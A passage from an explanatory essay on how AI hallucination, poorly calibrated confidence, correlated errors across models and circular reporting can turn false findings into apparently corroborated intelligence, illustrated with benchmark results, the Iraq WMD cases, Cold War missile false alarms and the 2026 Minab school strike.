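The best of the 35 models Roig tested made up an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions when the input was 32,000 tokens long, or very roughly 24,000 words. The median model did so about 25% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models he tested stayed below 10%, and one that had fabricated 7% of the time with short inputs reached about 70%. Models that were good at finding real facts were not always good at rejecting invented ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the questions about single documents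 correctly but made up answers to 53% of the trap questions. Roig works for an AI company. He tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and stronger models have since appeared.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, is a similar test of newer models. Its 204 questions ask about a metric that does not appear in a long document. GPT-5.5 avoided fabrication 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 only 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 made no errors, but it ran as an agent, so it could work through the document in several steps. Choosing the right model clearly helps, although this is a single test by an industry website.

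Cheng and colleagues at Google used a stricter standard, testing whether a supplied document supported everything in a long answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a different model, describes the scoring. AI judges first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then decide whether the document fully supports the remaining answers. One unsupported sentence can therefore make an otherwise accurate answer fail. GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time, but the score counts whole answers, so it doesn't mean that 30% of its sentences were false.

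Fan and colleagues examined citations in answers to questions about law, medicine, research and coding, which they had deliberately chosen to be hard. Outside coding, their software broke each answer into claims, opened the cited sources and checked whether they supported the claims. The software agreed with human checkers on about 88% of judgments about content, so small differences between models mean little.

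The AI company Vectara ranks language models on their summaries of a private set of articles. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a detection program has scored these summaries since 2023, and models add unsupported or contradictory material even when the source text is relevant. Vectara later introduced a harder benchmark to challenge models such as GPT-5, so a model's published rate of such errors could rise without any change in the model.

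The table converts accuracy scores into error rates where necessary.

| Source | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | Questions about details missing from supplied documents | Any made-up answer | Best model 1.19%, median about 25% (32,000 tokens) |
| Dilmegani | Questions about a metric missing from a long document | Making up evidence for it | GPT-5.5 1.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 18.6% |
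| Cheng and colleagues | Long answers based on a supplied document | An answer that strays from the document or misses the request | Gemini 2.5 Pro 25.8%, GPT-5 30.4%, Claude 4.5 Opus 37.9% |
| Fan and colleagues | Answers with citations | A claim whose source is wrong or doesn't support it; in coding, an answer with invented code | Claude Opus 4.5 60.0%, or 30.2% with web search |
| NewsGuard | Questions about false claims in the news | Repeating the false claim | Over 28% across 11 chatbots |

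No single hallucination rate exists, because some of these tests count claims and others count whole answers. The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five. Its error rate is 5%. But *Jais 3* considers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly and measures how often it abstained on them. By that measure, the same model hallucinated 100% of the time, because it never abstained.

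*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of knowledge across many subjects, found that a model's overall intelligence score did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate. None of these tests used intercepts or ships' manifests, so an intelligence agency would need to measure a model's error rate on the agency's own documents.

### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

Asking a chatbot how sure it is can help an analyst filter out bad answers only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely are true. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated after pretraining. The version the public uses, which also went through reinforcement learning (a form of post-training), was less well calibrated.

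Even the good result concerned the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to options A to D, whereas an analyst normally sees only the model's words. An intelligence agency is supposed to use "high confidence" to reflect the quality of the sources behind a judgment, but a chatbot can produce the phrase because it is common in intelligence reports.

Research reviewed in *CalibraRL* (2026) shows that models can partly assess their own knowledge, but they are often overconfident, and their estimates are less reliable on difficult tasks. In another 2026 study, *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, researchers used a model's internal activity to predict whether it needed an outside tool to answer a question. Their predictions scored between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and were substantially better than the model's written reasoning. A model may therefore contain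 useful information about uncertainty that doesn't reach the analyst reading its answer.

In the Jade Heron case, the analyst would do better to ask the chatbot which line of the manifest supports the claim. The chatbot may get that wrong too, but the analyst can check its answer against the manifest.

### What search and reasoning have improved

Web search has greatly reduced wrong references. Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, it cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, GPT-5.2 also cited mostly genuine sources, but those sources didn't support 51.6% of its claims. This was partly because many research papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found.

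A model that gets better at searching doesn't necessarily get better at staying within a document it is given. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on questions that required a search tool, against 63.9% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the newer model scored lower on staying within a supplied document, with 69.0% against 74.2%. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful. A search might find the Jade Heron's irrigation contract, but if it doesn't, line 3 is still blank and the model may fill it with a guess.

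Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, do not reliably hallucinate less. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, although the medium setting did worse than the low one. More reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.5. Fan and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning leads to longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

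Studies conflict on whether reasoning makes models more likely to admit ignorance. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test, found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer when they should. Fan and colleagues saw that pattern in DeepSeek's models but the opposite in GPT-5.2, so the effect probably depends on how the developer trains the model.

Setting a language model's "temperature" to zero seems to do little to make its answers more factual, though many users do it for that reason. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Roig compared temperature settings across 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, and a higher temperature gave fewer fabrications in 53% of them.

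In a long conversation, a model can repeat its own errors because it receives its earlier answers as part of each new input. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones. If the chatbot has already called the Jade Heron's tube "centrifuge parts", the analyst should check that claim in a new conversation or, better, against the manifest.

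## How a false finding gains credibility as it is passed on

A chatbot's false claim does little harm while it stays in one analyst's chat window. It becomes dangerous when other people repeat it, because each repetition can make the claim look better supported than it is. Suppose the chatbot has told the analyst that the Jade Heron's aluminium tube might be for centrifuges. The claim could then change like this:

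| Stage | Wording | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's answer | The tube could be suitable for centrifuges, but the manifest does not give its use. | Nothing yet |
| Analyst's report | The cargo includes tube suitable for centrifuges. | The blank on line 3 |
| Headquarters summary | The ship is carrying centrifuge components. | "Suitable for" |
| Another agency's report | Military reporting indicates that the ship is carrying centrifuge components. | The analyst, the chatbot and the manifest |

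Nobody in this chain lied, and each cut was routine editing. But the last reader sees neither the caveat nor the claim's provenance, which is the record of where the claim came from and what people or software did to it.

### Numbers and formats

Turning a judgment into a number can also hide doubt. In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship*, an unsigned summary of what appears to be the same essay, gives an example from 1 May 2011. President Obama's advisers had much the same evidence about a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but differed on how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was there. In the essay's hypothetical, an AI system merges their views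 into a probability of 63.7%. This figure would have some value, since an average of several estimates is often better than a typical single one, but Obama couldn't tell from it which evidence the doubters had rejected.

A standard format can also hide doubt about a finding. In the ship episode, the analyst used AI again to put the finding into the usual form. The Maritime Executive notes that the result looked like any other report and that commanders treated it as accurate. CHIP, a Polish technology outlet, calls this a kind of "laundering" of authority. Someone reading a chatbot's answer knows to be wary of it, but the next person sees a document that an analyst has handled.

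Readers used to have fairly good reason to trust a report written in the proper form. Writing one took time, and an analyst could hardly do it without reading the material, so the format was weak evidence that someone had done the reading. A language model can now produce the same format when nobody has read the material, but readers may go on trusting it out of habit.

Answers that sound relevant aren't a good sign of accuracy either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that those whose answers best addressed the question tended to be less correct. With only 15 models, this is weak evidence of a general pattern. It is more worrying that no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on free-text answers.

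### Circular reporting

Circular reporting occurs when a claim from one source returns through different channels and so appears to come from several sources. In the Jade Heron example, the first analyst might take the other agency's report as confirmation, without realising that it repeats the analyst's own. Corroboration must come from a source that does not depend on the first one.

Agencies protect their sources by describing them vaguely, for example as "a foreign government service", so a reader with two reports often can't tell whether both came from the same person and may treat them as independent confirmation.

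Two cases from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a false finding can gain credibility in this way without AI. "Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the case in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). German intelligence passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The DIA's collectors saw their role as passing on information and left it to analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. The analysts couldn't question him because the Germans would not give them access, so US agencies received properly formatted reports from a man none of them had vetted.

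The caveats then disappeared. In December 2000, a US intelligence paper attributed the claim that Iraq had produced biological agents to a single source and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2002, the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the US agencies, stated as fact that Baghdad had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. The commission found that the agencies still had almost no evidence except Curveball's account.

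In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four human sources supported the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The DIA had flagged one of them as a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn his report, which continued to look like corroboration. The CIA first interviewed another of the four, code-named Curveball, in March 2004, a year after the invasion, and withdrew his reporting two months later.

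Curveball was mostly a case of one source counted many times. The forged Niger documents, which described a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq, provide a clearer example of circular reporting. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the CIA issued three reports about such a deal between October 2001 and March 2002. All three came from one foreign intelligence service, and the second contained the supposed text of the agreement. The Silberman-Robb commission reported that the CIA eventually traced this reporting to the forgeries.

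Another government then seemed to confirm the story. In November 2002, a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. According to the Senate committee, Washington learned only in March 2003 that the French assessment was based on the same documents.

The State Department's intelligence bureau had already called the claim highly dubious in the October 2002 estimate, but its dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the passage on uranium. When copies of the documents reached Washington that month, one of the bureau's analysts noticed a suspicious embassy stamp. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, received copies in February 2003 and declared them fakes a month later. The forgeries were crude, so the main failure was that few people examined them.

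Some similar claims did not rely on the forgeries. In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush cited the British government for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The Butler Review, Britain's official inquiry into its intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, concluded in 2004 that the claim was well-founded, and that the British had other sources and had not seen the forgeries when they made their assessment. If the review was right, it would also have been a mistake to dismiss the British claim as a repetition of the forgeries, because it did not depend on them.

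### What AI changes

AI can make circular reporting faster and harder to spot. If the Jade Heron report enters a database that other analysts search with chatbots, a second analyst may ask about the ship and receive a new paragraph that repeats the report's claim in different words. Copied sentences can reveal that two reports share a source, but rewording removes that clue. A chatbot can also reword reports much faster than an analyst can.

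A chatbot can produce a false finding without anyone lying. Curveball had a motive to invent his story because he wanted asylum, and a suspicious interviewer could have asked about it. The Jade Heron's analyst may be honest but mistaken, in which case looking for a motive would not reveal the error.

A chatbot's answer could be easier to trace than Curveball's story was. Software can save the question, the documents it retrieved and the exact answer. An investigator can read these records in an afternoon, whereas American analysts waited years for access to Curveball. The records help only if the agency keeps them and each later report cites them.

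### How to count reports that share a source

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows how much double counting can matter. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

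The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 ships like the Jade Heron carries parts for a nuclear weapons program, and that an AI-assisted report would flag 80% of those ships and 4% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 4, or 20. One report raises the odds that a ship is carrying such parts to 20 to 999, or a probability of about 2%.

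Harmless ships are so much more common than guilty ones that even with an informative report, most flagged ships would be harmless. Among 1,000 ships, at most one would be guilty, but the reports would wrongly flag about 40 harmless ones.

Now suppose the commander has three reports. If they are independent, the commander can multiply the odds by 20 three times:

(1 ÷ 999) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 ÷ 999

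If the three reports are independent, the probability is about 89%. But if all three derive from one chatbot answer, the second and third would exist whether or not the answer was right, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at about 2%. A commander who didn't know the reports shared a source might order a boarding with only a 1 in 50 chance of finding anything.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If 1 in 10 such ships carried weapons parts, a single report would raise the probability to about 69%, so double counting would mislead the commander less. Double counting does the most harm when a claim is about a rare and alarming event.

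A likelihood ratio of 20 may also be too high for a chatbot. If an analyst asks which goods on the manifest could serve a nuclear program, the chatbot will probably list some whether the ship is guilty or harmless. The ratio would then be close to 1, and even the first report should barely change the commander's estimate of whether the ship is guilty.

### How often different models make the same mistake

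An analyst might check the first chatbot's answer with a chatbot from another company, but the two answers may not be independent. If they were, two flags would raise the probability that the Jade Heron is carrying weapons parts to about 29%. But suppose the second model flags 80% of the ships carrying weapons parts and half of the harmless ships that the first model flagged. The second flag's likelihood ratio is then 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, and it raises the probability from 2% to only about 3%.

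Researchers have measured how often models share errors, though not on intelligence reports. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than chance. Still, the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

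Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. An agency that bought both for a second opinion would almost never have seen them disagree when both were wrong.

The newest models also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges, where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average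 correlation:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent models (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so using different companies' models didn't help much.

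Adding weaker models made the group's judgments more independent, but more independent judges don't necessarily produce a better verdict if some of them are often wrong. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed group of 11 models was worth 3.8 independent judges. But on that test the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second test, about safety, the mixed group did better.

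Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and 30 from one model about 1.1. An analyst who asks a chatbot about line 3 five times and gets the same answer has evidence that the chatbot is consistent, but little additional evidence that the answer is correct.

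*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether a second model could catch the first one's errors. The researchers expected a checker from a different model family to share fewer errors with the original judge, but it didn't. Across six set-ups, replacing the judge's verdict with the second stage's gained 10 points where the two shared the fewest errors and 3 points where they shared the most. Six set-ups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is to be expected, because a second model can't correct an error it also makes. An agency choosing a checking model should therefore test which mistakes it shares with the first, rather than assume that a model from a different maker will make different ones.

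The highest correlation between different companies' models was in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of that 0.77 is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise", which is probably too strong.

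### When agencies share a model

The essay that HeadTopics summarises warns of "synthetic consensus", agreement between institutions that looks independent but comes partly from shared software. Its author expects the CIA, the DIA, the State Department and the military services to use the same underlying models, trained on overlapping data. If the Jade Heron's manifest misled one agency's model, it could mislead the others in the same way, and the president would see four agencies in agreement.

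This is a prediction, and little public evidence shows which model each agency uses for which task. But it is plausible, because only a few companies make leading models and the Pentagon already offers three companies' products through one portal. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the problem would remain even if each agency chose a different supplier.

In the Niger case, the State Department's analysts dissented in 2002 because they interpreted the reporting differently, although they had much the same reporting as everyone else. If every agency's first draft came from the same model, fewer analysts might start from a different interpretation. Human analysts also share training and assumptions, though, and most of the US agencies agreed about Iraq's weapons without AI.

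There is no clear evidence yet that models' errors are spreading to people. Spiro compared human forecasts on 179 questions before and after the launch of ChatGPT and found no significant shift towards the models' answers once he accounted for people moving towards the truth. However, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled and more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' answers. Tired analysts working to a deadline might defer more.

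CNN's sources on the ship episode made almost the opposite complaint, that agencies use different tools and have no common standard for checking them. Agencies could address both concerns by using several models under one verification rule. The essay's remedy is to design AI as a "benevolent antagonist" that looks for the strongest competing explanation and separates facts from inferences. For the Jade Heron, such a system might suggest that the tube was for irrigation. But it would be reading the same manifest as the first model, so agreement between the two would not count as corroboration. The irrigation company's purchase order would be independent evidence.

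## How alerting systems act on false inputs

Software can raise an alert without anyone reading a report first. An air-defence system, for example, tracks thousands of moving objects and picks out the few that may be attacking. It applies the same rules to a false input as to a true one, so it can raise a false alarm even when it works as designed.

### Scores and thresholds

The system combines repeated detections of each object into a track, a running record of its position, speed and course. It then scores how closely the track resembles hostile activity. A fast aircraft that flies towards a base without identifying itself might score 0.8, and an airliner on its usual route 0.01. The system raises an alert if a score is above a set threshold.

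Some hostile and harmless objects look alike, so any alert threshold will produce mistakes. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more airliners. The table uses invented figures for a system that follows 10,000 tracks a day, one of them hostile.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks detected | Harmless tracks flagged | False alerts a day | Average time between missed attackers | Share of alerts that are true |
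|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 1% | 100 | 1,000 days | 1% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 100 days | 9% |
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 1 | 10 days | 47% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a false alert does one unit of harm and a missed attacker does 1,000. The middle threshold then causes about 20 units of harm a day, 10 from false alerts and 10 from the 1% chance of a miss. The low and high thresholds each cause about 101. The low threshold would be best if a miss did 100,000 times as much harm as a false alert, and the high one would be best if it did only ten times as much.

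The harm from a false alert depends on how people respond. Sending soldiers to a bunker for nothing wastes an hour, while firing at an airliner can kill everyone on board. An alert that could lead to missile fire should therefore require much stronger evidence than one that sends soldiers to a bunker.

Failing to detect a real attack can also be deadly. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, which carries an Associated Press account of the Army's investigation, reports that radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 am. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear, and the drone hit their command post about 20 minutes later. CBS News' *Army investigation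 defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that US and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's attacks in the war's opening hours. Nothing published links the miss to a threshold setting, and a lower threshold can't help if the radar never picks up the drone.

### Why most alerts about rare events are false

A false alarm rate of 0.1% means that the system flags 0.1% of harmless tracks, not that 99.9% of its alerts are true. With 9,999 harmless tracks a day, that gives about ten false alerts, against 0.99 true ones, so only about one alert in eleven is true. Bayes' rule, from the previous section, gives the same answer.

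The same equipment would look far more reliable in a major war. If 100 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, it would raise 99 true alerts and about ten false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be true. An officer who learned to trust the system during an air raid would therefore trust it too much when few tracks were hostile.

The US missile warning system is an extreme case of this because the threat is very rare. Its satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. After a series of false alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they call it "a continuing problem" to keep the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators.

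Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers reportedly held 3,703 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which turned out to be an attack.

The military handled false inputs by making each further step harder to reach. A "missile display conference" involved duty officers at the command posts. If the threat still seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order precautions. Hart and Goldwater list only four of these in 1979 and 1980. The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, and no one had ever called one.

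### What a second sensor adds

The simplest way to sort true alerts from false ones is to check them with a different sensor. Suppose a second sensor detects 99% of hostile tracks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which makes it ten times as prone to false alarms as the first. If its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's, it will confirm about 0.1 of the ten false alerts each day and 0.98 of the 0.99 true ones:

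0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1) = 0.91

When the system acts only if both sensors agree, about nine in ten confirmed alerts are true, compared with one in eleven before. However, it misses an attacker about every 50 days instead of every 100, and it has to wait for the second sensor.

The improvement depends on the sensors making different mistakes. If the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's false alerts, five false alerts a day are still confirmed, and only 16% of confirmed alerts are true. A second screen showing the first sensor's data would confirm all ten false alerts, so the share of true alerts would stay at 9%, though two officers might feel much surer of an alert than one would.

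American missile warning uses sensors that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. Sunlit cloud might register as heat on a satellite's sensor, but it wouldn't produce the radar track of a missile.

A false alarm rate describes a sensor's everyday mistakes with real objects, but not false alarms caused by a technician's test data, a broken chip or a forged signal. Raising the alarm threshold does little to prevent these false alarms because the false input can look like an overwhelming attack.

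### Test data in a live system: NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. It also appeared at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, and at the Pentagon's command centre.

During a test of NORAD's computers, data from software that simulated an attack somehow passed into the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong.

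Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. In Washington, a military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Robert Gates, who worked with Brzezinski and later ran the CIA, retold the story in his memoirs. The assistant first reported about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

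Gates wrote this years later from what Brzezinski had told him, so the exact numbers and timing may be wrong. The declassified documents confirm the false alarm and show how worried Moscow was. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Data from the other sensors stopped this false alarm. Asking whether the attack looked realistic would have been much less useful, because a simulation is supposed to look realistic. Agreement among several command posts did not help either, because their screens all drew on the same false data.

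NORAD then built a separate test centre for $16 million so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that this should prevent another false alert of the same kind. A separate test centre is a sounder remedy than telling technicians to be careful, because it keeps test data off the live computer. An AI system that reads everything in a database faces a similar risk if someone stores an exercise report with the real ones.

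### A faulty chip: NORAD, 1980

At about 2:26 am on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later, it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, while the command post telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After an interval, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

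NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip, priced at 46 cents by GAO in 1985, failed in the equipment that assembled the messages and began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working correctly.

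Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the displays did not follow the sequence officers expected of an attack, and the numbers differed greatly between command posts.

Having two displays of the same feed helped in this case because the chip corrupted each message differently. Comparing copies of a message can reveal damage in transit but not an error in the original, so agreement between the screens was worthless in 1979.

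Strategic Air Command could also see data from the satellites and some of the radars without going through NORAD. This was the most important safeguard, but officers had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. After the incident, the command told officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's messages with this data before alerting the crews.

NORAD made the line checks look different from attack warnings, so that a stray digit could no longer turn one into the other. It also installed a screen that showed its staff the warnings they were sending to other command posts, which they previously had no way of seeing.

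Proving that a 46-cent chip caused the false warnings was difficult. NORAD ran its system in the same configuration and reproduced the false warnings on 6 June, which sent bomber crews to their aircraft again. According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again under tests. Engineers, whose work Hart and Goldwater list in an appendix, later concluded that the chip was to blame.

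People still disagree about how dangerous the 1980 alarm was. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly and starting engines was a reversible precaution. GAO later told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same fault could have been much worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

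The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year. If each test created half an hour of ambiguity, a false alert at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 300 chance of falling within one of those periods. This estimate is probably too high, since most tests would not have looked like an attack on North America. But the system produced false alerts repeatedly, and in a crisis officers would have had more reason to believe them.

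Hart and Goldwater found the outcome reassuring but had reservations about the response. There was "an air of confusion" after officers decided that the data was false, and the senators asked whether the same crews would have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of bad data. Their concern applies to any system that often raises false alarms, since each one gives people another reason to dismiss a real alarm.

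### Sunlight on clouds: the Soviet Union, 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile. The computers then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre near Moscow, had to decide whether the warning was real.

This time the input came from a real observation rather than a simulation or a broken message. Sunlight had struck high-altitude clouds at a rare angle to the satellites' orbits, and the system misidentified it as the heat of rocket motors.

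Relations between the Soviet Union and the United States were especially bad. On 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared that Washington was planning a surprise nuclear attack. Petrov treated the warnings as a false alarm. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors at the time.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 missile warning to be false, later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, since a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had also found nothing after several minutes.

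The small number of reported missiles was strong but not conclusive evidence of a false alarm, because a country might fire a few missiles by accident or aim them at the enemy's leaders before a larger attack. The officer was right to distrust the satellites that night, but an officer who habitually distrusted them would also have dismissed a real warning.

Soviet ground radar couldn't detect anything beyond the horizon, so in the first minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not the missiles existed. An empty screen was therefore weak evidence against an attack until the missiles should have come into view. Petrov had to make a judgment before radar could provide an independent check.

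A person's judgment, with some help from a second sensor, stopped this alarm. This case is less reassuring than the American ones because another officer on duty that night might have judged differently. It isn't known what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had endorsed the warning. Engineers later corrected the fault by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different type of orbit, which saw the clouds from another angle.

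### Outdated records: Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, because of an error that nothing stopped. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

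The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In October, anonymous sources said officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. Public information therefore comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations, chiefly Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times, CNN and the New York Times. Their accounts agree that the main error was in US records, which listed the school as a military site.

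The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) reported that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency's "target coding" still marked it as a military target when the file reached Central Command.

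The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building later, but no one updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

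More data does not necessarily correct an error. The United States had the right information, but not in the target database, and every later product that drew on that database repeated the old label. A recent photograph would have been an independent check if someone had compared it with the label.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. They said that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

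Speed made the checks harder, as US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets and that the Pentagon had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. If only 1% of target records were as wrong as this one, a thousand strikes would hit ten wrong places.

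US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which people check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for the school.

### Whether AI caused the Minab strike

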